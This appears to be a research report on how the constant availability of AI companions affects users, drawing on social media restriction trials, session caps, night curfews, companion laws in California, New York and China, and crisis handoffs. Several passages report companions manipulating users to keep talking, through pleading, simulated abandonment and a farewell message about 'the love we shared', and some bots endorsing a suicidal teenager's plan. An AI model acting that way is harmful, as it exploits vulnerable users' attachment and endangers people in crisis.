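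An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations with the longer break from Facebook and by 0.041 with the longer break from Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. The average change across the two platforms was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

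Heavy users did not benefit significantly more than light users, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, which blocked AI assistants. Women aged 18 to 24 showed the clearest benefit from leaving Instagram, an improvement of 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

### Ten minutes per platform

A daily cap is closer to a restriction on availability, because people keep the service but can't use it without limit. In *No More FOMO*, Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 143 students at the University of Pennsylvania either to carry on as usual or to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks, students with the cap were less lonely and less depressed than the others.

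The students whose social media use was capped became less lonely, but they did not report significantly more support from other people. HealthDay (2018) adds that the groups did not differ in anxiety, self-esteem or fear of missing out. It is therefore unclear whether the students became less lonely because they saw more of their friends or because they spent less time looking at other people's lives. The cap also did not restrict when they could use social media, so a student could have used all 30 minutes at three in the morning.

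Students may have benefited just from tracking their use. According to Harvard Health's *Does social media make you lonely?*, the researchers linked decreases in anxiety and fear of missing out to students monitoring their own time. A trial that limits time with an AI companion would therefore need a comparison group that tracks its time but has no limit.

### Combining the trials

Reviews that combine these experiments disagree about whether restriction helps. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found that well-being improved by 0.17 standard deviations, described there as "only weak support" for restriction. A 2026 review of 35 experiments, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, is more favourable, with improvements of 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for well-being. But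 *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) found no significant effect on positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction in ten studies with 4,674 people.

The last of these reviews included only complete abstinence. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* found a significant improvement for limits but not for abstinence. The difference between the two was not significant, however, so the trials cannot establish that either is better.

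Researchers also disagree about how long people need to stay away. In a 2024 review of 27 experiments, Ferguson concluded that the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed the review in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and objected that Ferguson had not considered the length of the restriction. In the favourable 2026 review, longer restrictions were associated with larger improvements in depression, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern.

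Participants in these trials know they have given something up, and many presumably expect to feel better. That could explain why the 2020 Facebook trial, whose control group also took a break, found only about a third of the average benefit in Burnell and colleagues' review. The trial could also have missed some of the benefit if most of it comes in the first week.

ScienceBlog describes a 2026 review of 40 randomised experiments, none of which included anyone under 16. Several found that people felt worse after cutting back. The World Happiness Report (2026) nevertheless counts such experiments among seven lines of evidence that social media is not reasonably safe for children and adolescents. Most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* (Robertson, Barrie and colleagues) describes a plan to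 have people in 23 countries reduce their use for two weeks.

### Habit and temptation

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), later published in the *American Economic Review*, separates two reasons why people spend more time on an app than they would like. One is habit, where using an app today increases the desire to use it later. The other is a lack of self-control, where people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

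They represent habit as a stock that use builds up and time wears down:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = ρ(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the stock of habit in the current period, *x*ₜ is the amount of use, and ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. The higher ρ is, the longer past use matters.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a man has used social media for 100 minutes a day for years. His stock has settled at 100, because 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. If he cuts down to 60 minutes for one period, the stock drops to 0.5 × (100 + 60) = 80. If he then goes back to 100 minutes, it recovers to 90 after one period and 95 after two. In practice, a weaker habit would make him want less than 100 minutes, so the recovery would be slower.

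The model represents temptation as an extra pull, γ, that people feel when they choose in the moment but leave out of their plans. Someone with a γ of zero uses an app as much as they intended, but someone with a high γ may still be on it at midnight after meaning to look at it for ten minutes before bed.

To measure both, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and followed 1,933 of them to the end. They tracked the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day. They paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. Use in this group fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The evidence of habit is that use stayed lower than in the control group after the payments stopped, by 19 minutes a day for the next three weeks and by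 12 minutes a day for the three weeks after that.

Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance. They could have made the paid weeks easier by cutting down right away, but they reduced their use by only about 5 minutes a day, even though they accurately predicted how long the payments' effects would last. People apparently understand that habits build up but don't act on that knowledge. Similarly, a companion user might start a late conversation despite knowing that it makes the next one more likely.

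The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Participants didn't have to use it and weren't paid to. Those with access to the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the others. If people had been using the apps exactly as much as they wanted, they would have had no reason to restrict themselves.

Habit makes temptation more harmful, because giving in today strengthens the desire tomorrow. The study's model, which includes both habit and temptation, predicts that use would eventually fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, if people had no self-control problems. Unlike the measured difference of 22 minutes, this prediction depends on the model's assumptions.

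The model has no term for availability, but it suggests that availability would matter through temptation, which can affect behaviour only when the app is within reach. Round-the-clock access gives temptation more opportunities to do so. For a person with no self-control problem, the same access should lead to no unwanted use. This is close to the multiplier reading, with availability multiplying temptation.

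Unwanted use is not necessarily harmful. Both the payments and the limits reduced signs of addiction, such as using the phone for longer than intended. The payments improved overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. The limits improved it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Neither significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

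### Who would choose a limit

Many people who would not look for a time limit will set one if it is easy. At the start, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in time limits on their apps, and 42% thought they used their phones the right amount. Yet when a survey took people through the steps, 89% of those with the limit-setting tool set limits that would have reduced their normal use. More than three weeks after the last survey, 78% still had such limits. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

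Participants did not always obey the limits. Applied strictly, the limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day across all apps, more than twice the actual reduction on the six main ones. The gap arose mainly because people gave themselves extra time. Some could do so immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and a third group could not extend a limit at all. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain that a short wait might be enough because people feel less temptation when deciding whether to use an app in five minutes than when deciding whether to use it now. A limit that nobody can relax is firmer, but people may abandon the tool when they have a good reason to keep using an app.

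Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%, according to the same brief's estimates. A uniform cap would therefore be pointless for some users and too loose for others. Both the payments and the limits also helped people more if they had already wanted to cut down.

This supports offering limits to AI companion users who regret how long they spend talking, but it is a poor argument for imposing limits on someone who talks to a companion every night because nobody else will answer, and who would make the same choice the next morning. Teenagers are a harder case. Allcott and colleagues expect them to have little demand for tools that limit use, because they may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them.

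### Where the time went

Restricting social media can undo displacement only if people spend the freed time with one another. In the 2018 trial, people who left Facebook reported spending more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. Later trials recorded phone use directly and had less encouraging results.

| Restriction | Reduction on the restricted apps (minutes a day) | Change on other phone apps (minutes a day) |
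|---|---|---|
| Deactivating Facebook, 2020 | 37 | About +28 |
| Deactivating Instagram, 2020 | 20 | About +20 |
| Self-set limits | 22 | +12 |
| Payments to cut down | 56 | No detectable change |

Leaving Facebook reduced phone use by an average of only 9 minutes a day, and leaving Instagram barely reduced it. People may have spent even those 9 minutes on laptops or televisions, which the software could not track, rather than with friends or asleep. Participants in the 2018 trial may have overestimated how much their social lives changed, or people may have had fewer places to go in autumn 2020, during the pandemic.

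The payments produced a different pattern from the limits, and Allcott and colleagues do not settle on a reason. The payments may have made people think about their overall phone use, whereas a limit only closed one app while they were still holding the phone.

The Instagram result fits poorly with the direct reading of constant availability. People spent as long on their phones as before and had just as much entertainment instantly available at any hour, yet they felt slightly better, if the small effect is real. Allcott and colleagues infer that the experience of using Instagram mattered more than time online. By the same logic, replacing a manipulative companion with a better one could help a user more than limiting the hours it is available.

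Companion users could switch in the same way, since many already have a second chatbot. But blocking AI assistants as a group led people to see others in person slightly more often, which suggests that how many services a restriction covers may matter as much as how strict it is.

The broadest restriction is blocking the internet on people's phones. In a large experiment, two weeks without mobile internet improved well-being, mental health and sustained attention. The researchers describe the gain in mental health as greater than that from antidepressants, although comparisons between separate studies are rough. People can still go online at a desk, so the block mainly removes the constant connection. But it does so for work email, news, games and everything else at once, and losing constant access to any of these could account for the benefit.

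### Closing the apps at night

Closing hours seem most likely to help with sleep, but the trials have seldom tested them. In the digital addiction experiment, both the payments and the limits made people less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones, but neither specifically targeted nighttime use.

Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study for the British government, comes closer. The research company interviewed 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents before and after a month of restrictions on six platforms, including Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram. It conducted 309 interviews before the month began. The study's three restrictions correspond fairly well to different parts of constant availability.

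| Restriction | What it limited | Main benefits described | Main problems described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day on each app | Amount of use | More deliberate use | Interrupted conversations, lowest compliance |
| No access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Hours of access | Most consistent improvement in sleep | Heavier use before 9 p.m. and early in the morning |
| Removing the apps | All access | Better concentration, calm after the first week | Greatest loss of contact with friends |

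The curfew changed only the hours when teenagers could use the apps, and no such comparison has been made for AI companions. Of the restrictions, families found the curfew the easiest to enforce and were most likely to continue it voluntarily. Daytime use stayed much the same, so the reported improvement in sleep did not require teenagers to give up social media.

This is still weak evidence about causation. Savanta took families' preferences into account when forming the groups, some participants followed a different restriction from the one they were assigned, and nobody measured sleep or phone use objectively. Parents who impose a curfew may also start sending their children to bed earlier. Savanta presents the findings as exploratory.

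Teenagers in all three groups found ways around the rules, often by switching to an old phone or a tablet. National bans have had similar problems. Think Global Health's *The Rise of Social Media Bans* reports that the share of Australian children aged 10 to 15 with a social media account fell only from 52% to 42% in the three months after the country's ban.

Some participants lost a way of coping as well as a distraction. One 14-year-old in the group that removed the apps had said that watching funny videos on TikTok helped when they were upset. Other teenagers found this kind of use harder to stop and sometimes regretted it later. Watching videos for comfort resembles turning to an AI companion, except that the user can't tell the videos what happened.

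### The pressure to be reachable

On social media, users have to be available too. A group chat may continue all evening, and absent teenagers miss the jokes and perhaps the plans. One parent in the British study described friends arranging their whole weekend on Snapchat on a Thursday or Friday night. Participants felt cut off during the restrictions partly because their friends were still online, and they were more willing to accept rules that applied to everyone.

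Sunstein (2026) argues in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that many people use social media because others do, and would be better off if everyone used it less. They would pay far less to use the platforms than they would demand to give them up. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues call this a collective problem because a person who leaves alone risks being left out, even if the whole group would prefer to leave.

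An AI companion is available to the user, but the user doesn't have to be available in return. The conversation stops when the user leaves, whereas a group of classmates would keep talking. A companion can imitate social pressure by pleading with the user to stay, but a user who ignores the plea doesn't lose a place in a group of friends. Restricting a companion should therefore cause less of the isolation that the British teenagers described, at least among users who have friends.

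Some of the benefits may not carry over to restricting companions either. Part of the relief from leaving Instagram could come from seeing fewer enviable lives or having fewer messages to answer, and a companion may never have caused either problem. A companion is also harder to replace because it responds to the particular user. Someone who loses access to a video app can find similar videos elsewhere, but not another companion that remembers their divorce. That might strengthen both the temptation to return and the distress of being shut out.

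Social media trials also have limits that would apply to trials of companions. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that they usually study people who quit after years of use, and quitting may not reverse the effects of joining. A teenager who has learned to compare herself with others may keep doing so during three weeks offline. Similarly, a man who stopped confiding in his friends after he got a companion may not start again in the two weeks after it shuts down.

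Felton's main objection is that a participant quits while everybody else stays online, so a trial can't measure how mass adoption changes life even for people who never join. This is less of a problem for companions when people use them alone, but it returns if friends call each other less often because each has a companion to talk to. Felton suggests that randomising whole groups could be valuable for studying widespread access to generative AI. For companions, researchers could restrict night-time access for some groups of friends and not others, then ask everyone in both sets of groups, including those who had never used a companion, how often somebody had called.

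## Time limits, breaks and closing hours

Most laws on the length of AI companion sessions require only reminders, which users can dismiss. From July 2027, California will set stricter limits for under-18s, capping use by default at one hour per session and two hours a day. The case for compulsory limits on adults is much weaker, partly because nobody knows what happens to an isolated person who turns to a companion at 3 a.m. and finds it unavailable.

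Each possible measure changes a different part of constant availability.

| Measure | What it changes | Easy way round it | Who could lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Nothing, though it offers a moment to stop | Dismiss it | Somebody upset who takes it as a rejection |
| Daily cap | Total amount of use | Open another app | Somebody who runs out of time before a bad night |
| Closing hours | Hours of access | Open another app, or chat more before closing | Isolated people and night-shift workers |
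| Slower replies | Immediacy | Open another app | Somebody in a panic |
| Scheduled sessions | The user's power to start a conversation | Open another app | People whose distress is unpredictable |
| A companion that ends the session | Length of a session | Start a new session | Somebody halfway through a painful story |
| Tapering | Frequency over weeks or months | Open another app | Strongly attached users |
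| Self-set limits | Whatever the user chooses | Change the setting | Somebody who sets a strict limit and then has a crisis |

The evidence for most of these measures comes from social media trials and human services rather than from companions.

### Break reminders

OpenAI began showing break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Users can dismiss the message and keep chatting. The company announced the reminders the day they began, so the announcement had no data on whether people take the breaks.

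Governments have since made reminders compulsory, with different intervals and messages.

| Law | Status | Reminder | Who gets it | Duty in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force since 5 November 2025 | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours: this is not a human | Everyone | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | At least every three hours: take a break, and this is not a human | Users the operator knows are minors | Refer any user to a crisis service |
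| China, Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | After every two hours of continuous use: watch your time | Everyone | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| California, SB 1119 | Main duties start on 1 July 2027 | Periodically, with no fixed interval: this is AI | Under-18s, or everyone if the operator does not determine ages | Refer the child to a crisis service and, if the threat is imminent, alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline |

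New York's rule, *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), does not require companies to suggest a break, but the governor's office presents it as a way to "interrupt extended use" (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*). A separate section, *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to services such as the 988 crisis line.

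A 2025 draft of California's SB 243, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required reminders every three hours for all users. It would also have required companies to take steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a pattern that critics of companion apps associate with compulsive use. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the draft. The final law kept the reminders only for users known to be minors, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It also dropped the provision on rewards.

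China requires companies to give all users, adults as well as children, a time reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), lists this separately from the duty to give users who show signs of dependence a prominent notice that the replies come from AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists the time reminder among the duties owed to users who show signs of dependence.

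MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists nine other American states that had passed companion laws by the middle of 2026. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. All nine states also require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

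Few sessions last long enough to trigger any of these reminders, since most companion users in the MIT survey said their sessions lasted less than an hour. Someone in New York who starts chatting at 11 p.m. gets the first repeat notice at 2 a.m., after most of the damage to that night's sleep is done. Someone who chats for eight hours without a break gets two repeat notices. A short pause may also restart the three-hour count, depending on how the company measures it.

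The wording of a reminder may matter as much as how often it appears. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argues in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people start to treat a companion as human even though they know it is AI, and that an interruption curbs their growing attachment. Karen Shen, who led the study of chatbot addiction on Reddit, tells UBC News that some users don't realise chatbots are not real. Her team also recommends reminders that the chatbot is not human.

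A reminder that the companion is artificial could help a user who is confused about this, but most attached users probably know already. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, knowing this did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. A message giving the time would at least tell someone who is up too late something new.

Companies could easily measure whether reminders work by showing them to a random half of users and comparing how soon each group stops, but the laws don't require this. Starting in July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they make, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. In China, safety assessments must cover how long people use a service, which could at least show regulators whether long sessions become rarer.

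### Daily caps for children

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The act is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His family says a chatbot played a role in his death.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets four defaults for users under 18. Companies must limit a continuous session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, switch off push notifications, and stop the companion from using earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A parent can raise the time limits or, for a child under 16, block access.

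The act therefore limits how long teenagers can chat each day, but not when. A 15-year-old could use the whole allowance between 2 and 4 a.m. with a short pause in the middle, and the act's definitions set no minimum length for the pause. The daily cap applies separately to each company, so a teenager with three apps from different companies could chat for six hours a day. But switching off notifications removes one reason to pick up the phone at night, and switching off memory might weaken teenagers' bond with the companion. If teenagers' sleep improves after July 2027, researchers will struggle to tell which of the four changes was responsible.

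SB 1119 also deletes the reminder that SB 243 requires for minors every three hours. The amended section has no start date of its own, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so the old reminder may lapse six months before the new caps begin.

A cap can also stop a companion from detecting a crisis. If a girl uses her two hours after school and feels suicidal at midnight, she can't message the companion, so it can't detect the danger, refer her to a helpline or alert her parents. The clauses that set the caps make no exception for a child in distress. A company could avoid this by allowing a short crisis conversation after the time runs out, although some children would learn to claim a crisis to keep chatting.

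OpenAI supported the act. In a letter to the governor, it welcomed the bill's recognition that "AI is not social media" and the attempt to preserve educational features. The company evidently expects the rules to cover ChatGPT.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. In the meantime it capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos.

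This was a good opportunity for a natural experiment, because 18-year-olds kept the access that 17-year-olds lost. Researchers could have asked both groups about sleep and friends before and after the change. Teenagers who lied about their age would have made the comparison less accurate, and the final step removed the companion rather than restricting its hours. But while the caps were falling, the companions themselves stayed much the same, which is close to the comparison that chatbot trials lack.

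China's rules for minors mostly concern the kind of relationship an AI companion offers. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like companions to children under 14. They must also provide a mode for minors with options for limiting time, but the rules don't set a specific limit in minutes.

These rules work only if companies can identify children. Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary in Chinese state media, says that apps' modes for minors are often a formality that teenagers can easily bypass. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* describes one such mode, on ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang, which leaves only four characters, all of them teachers or homework helpers. But the app does not switch the mode on by default, and children can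 register with an adult's ID or phone number.

### Closing at night

Closing hours are the most direct way to protect sleep. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and set quiet hours when the teenager cannot use it. The teenager could presumably open a different chatbot. The British social media pilot offers weak but encouraging evidence for such a curfew.

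A parent who sets quiet hours knows the child and is probably in the same house, but a company that closed its companion to all adults at night would know much less about its users. Some would go to sleep, which would be a clear gain. A night-shift worker would lose a conversation in the middle of their working day. Someone who lives alone and is awake with grief might phone a helpline, scroll through videos or lie in bed until morning.

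Whether closing a companion at night does more good than harm depends heavily on how many users have nobody else to talk to and how much they would lose. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 adults would use a companion at 3 a.m., and closing it would give 95 of them an extra half hour of sleep but leave five with nobody to talk to. If each of the 95 gains one unit of well-being, closing does more good than harm only if each of the five loses less than 19 units. If 20 people have nobody else, the threshold falls to four. Half an hour of sleep is a modest gain, and the loss to somebody who is suicidal could be far more than 19 times as large.

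No survey has established how many night-time users are in that position. The Dutch trial found no clear benefit from out-of-hours calls to therapists, which is mildly reassuring, but all its patients had a therapist to see during the week.

Companies could keep most of the benefit by closing the companion at night by default and letting adults reopen it after a five-minute wait. The digital addiction experiment used this method for some of its limits. The wait would give people a chance to reconsider while still letting those who need the companion use it. But people with the least control over their use might sit through the wait every night.

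A companion could also stay available after midnight but become less absorbing, with no role-play, flirting or questions designed to prolong the chat. If constant availability mainly multiplies the effects of those features, this would address the problem without denying anyone access.

### Slower replies and scheduled sessions

An app could gradually lengthen the wait between messages, perhaps after the first hour. But delays would affect users unevenly. In the Taiwanese experiment, they put off younger adults much more than older ones, and they would be hardest on somebody who opens the app in a panic. Companies might also charge for faster replies, and the limit would then apply mainly to people who couldn't pay.

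Scheduled sessions would protect sleep and leave most of the day free, but they probably wouldn't prevent attachment. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, attachment developed even though participants used the AI on a fixed schedule. A schedule might even strengthen a bond by making the companion part of a daily routine, as weekly television programmes became part of their audiences' routines. It would also leave people without support if they were distressed outside the agreed time. Lifeline Australia kept its ordinary line open when it began phoning frequent callers. A companion could similarly offer a regular session without refusing contact in between.

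### Companions that let the user go

A companion could also end a conversation. After 40 minutes on the same quarrel, for example, it might suggest sleeping on it, say goodnight and stop replying until morning. Few people would object to the suggestion or the goodnight, but the silence could feel like abandonment to someone who has just disclosed something painful.

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on companions that try to keep the user talking. SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to ensure that companions don't discourage children from taking breaks or suggest that they need to return often. According to Just Security, laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 restrict reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment when the user is a minor. China's rules also protect adults, requiring a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and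 forbidding it from obstructing them by continuing the conversation.

These rules should save little time in a typical session, because manipulative farewells delayed people only briefly in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. The rules may matter more to users who are trying to leave for good. UBC News quotes a message that Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love we shared". Someone who had decided to quit might well change their mind after reading it.

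Companies could taper contact for users who want to leave but find it too hard to stop at once, much as Australian researchers proposed for frequent helpline callers. Character.AI lowered its cap quickly and users had not chosen the taper, so it is weak evidence of how a voluntary one would work. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend technical and emotional support for leaving, including letting users control what the companion remembers and take their data elsewhere. Moving a companion's memories to another service may ease the loss, but it also makes it easier to carry on as before.

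### Limits that users set for themselves

Self-set limits have the best evidence of any measure here, though that evidence comes from research on social media. In the digital addiction experiment, they reduced use but did not clearly improve well-being.

Users who delete a companion app can easily reinstall it. A company could offer a firmer limit by locking the account during hours the user chose on a calmer day. The user could allow emergency access or name a friend who can unlock it.

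This approach respects people who are happy with their use, but it misses those who don't see a problem. It also depends on companies to promote a tool that reduces the use of their product. As with social media, a prompt at sign-up might persuade people who would not look for the tool, so a regulator could reasonably require companies to offer it then.

### Closures and migration in China

In China, the largest companies responded to the new rules by removing companions, although the Measures do not prohibit adults from having a virtual partner. Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026, announced in early July that they would close the characters users had built. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. Just Security attributes these decisions partly to the vagueness of "sustained emotional interaction", the term that determines which services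 the Measures cover. An app store can remove a service that breaks the rules, so closing a feature may have seemed safer than arguing over the definition.

Users had about ten days' notice of the closures. Just Security describes people mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, and others angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover over two years of daily conversation. Some parents of young children were relieved. The Measures require companies to announce a closure in advance but set no minimum notice period, and giving longer notice would have cost the companies little.

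Smaller companion apps kept running, so users could migrate to services with fewer safeguards. A time limit could also lead users to migrate, and more easily, because a user locked out for the night needs only a temporary replacement. The number who would switch is uncertain, since Soulmate users and #Keep4o protesters responded differently to their losses.

The risk that users will move to apps without limits is a good reason to apply the same rules to every company, and China tries to do this by making app stores check that a service has filed its safety assessment. It is a weaker argument against having limits at all, because even a limit that is easy to evade stops people who would rather go to sleep than set up a new app. But the people most likely to evade it are probably those with the strongest need or the least control over their use, so a fall in average use could hide a worse outcome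 for them.

### Rules for adults

Limits are easier to justify for children, since parents and schools already restrict what they do at night. With adults, a company or government has to justify overriding a choice that may be sensible. A therapist quoted in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* argues for respecting that choice. China's Measures encourage companies to develop companions for older people but forbid them from aiming to replace social contact.

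Just Security argues that governments should treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age, and that American law focuses too narrowly on children and suicide. It also concedes that "one person's harmless comfort is another's dependency". That is a strong reason to regulate manipulative design, which no user needs, before regulating hours. An isolated person at 3 a.m. would lose nothing if AI companions were banned from pleading with users to stay, but a closing time could take away the only conversation available.

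However, regulators can't entirely separate the two age groups. Under SB 1119, a company that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, and can lift the caps only for people it actually knows to be adults. From July 2027, a widower in California who uses such an app could lose access to his companion after an hour, and would have to prove his age to the company that stores his private conversations to get it back.

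## Handoffs to people

In tests, chatbots from the largest AI companies nearly always suggest human help when a user mentions suicide, while dedicated companion apps do so far less often. Researchers know much less about how many users then contact anyone. A user in crisis at three in the morning may turn first to a companion because it is always available, but the companion also gives them an easier alternative to phoning a stranger.

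### From a phone number to a transfer

Handoffs differ mainly in how much they leave to the user.

| Form, from weakest to strongest | What the user still has to do | Who else learns of the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline number | Call, wait for an answer and explain | Nobody, unless the user calls |
| Encouraging contact with a friend | Choose somebody and find the words | Nobody, unless the user gets in touch |
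| Helping to write the message | Send it | The friend, if the user sends it |
| Alerting a chosen contact | Name the contact beforehand | The contact, and any staff who review the chat |
| Transferring the user to a trained person | Agree, then start talking | The trained person |

The weakest form of handoff, referral to a helpline, is also the most common, and it is roughly what most of the new companion laws require. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. The company also planned one-click access to emergency services and was exploring a network of licensed professionals that people could reach through ChatGPT.

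The best evidence for the middle of the table comes from an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. The participants were not in crisis, though, and telling a sister about suicidal thoughts is harder than most difficult conversations.

A stronger handoff isn't always better. Someone who is afraid of their family may be safer with an anonymous helpline than with an alert to a parent.

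### Detecting a crisis

If a man tells his AI companion at one in the morning that he is tired of everything, the companion first has to recognise that he may mean more than ordinary tiredness. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers posed as troubled teenagers to ten therapy and companion bots. All ten responded to explicit mentions of suicide or violence, but three missed the meaning of a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity" and supported it.

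Detection gets harder as conversations get longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. This is unusually direct evidence that one part of constant availability, unlimited conversation length, creates a risk. Engineers can reduce this fault without limiting anyone's access.

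OpenAI has since reported progress, estimating in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further 50% gain in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The announcement gives no starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

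The same update introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. Without something like them, a session limit could backfire, because the man might reach the limit and start a new chat with a companion that had no record of what he had said ten minutes earlier.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates for an average week. OpenAI does not appear to have updated them since.

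| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Per million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added up. The rows also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress better or worse. The low figure for attachment isn't necessarily reassuring, because it covers everyone who uses ChatGPT for any purpose, and only a small share of them use it as a companion.

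OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, and that a system sensitive enough to find most real cases will also flag some people who are in no danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 out of 100,000 users are at risk and the software catches 90% of them, or 135. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other users, there will be about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly nine in ten flagged users will not be at risk. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, there would still be about 100 false alarms alongside the 135 real cases.

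A false alarm costs little when the companion only shows a phone number. It matters much more when the company contacts somebody's mother.

### Wording and refusal

Most tests of crisis responses stop once the chatbot has offered a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens next, using 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. In each, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every referral with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". After ten refusals, or as soon as the chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

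Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. After that the chatbots differed enormously, as these five show.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that asked about barriers to getting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% | 2% |
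| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 89% | 97% | 2% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34% | 98% | 1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The first two columns are shares of conversations and the last two are shares of replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral after one refusal, though it kept asking about safety and usually raised the referral again later. The ideal number of repetitions is unknown, but a person who is given the same phone number ten times may well close the app.

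Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what stood in the way. The man in the example might have refused because he had no phone credit, or because he had called a helpline last month and felt dismissed. Nepal and colleagues compare the chatbots with laypeople who take gatekeeper training, a kind of suicide prevention course that teaches them to work through such obstacles and connect the person to help.

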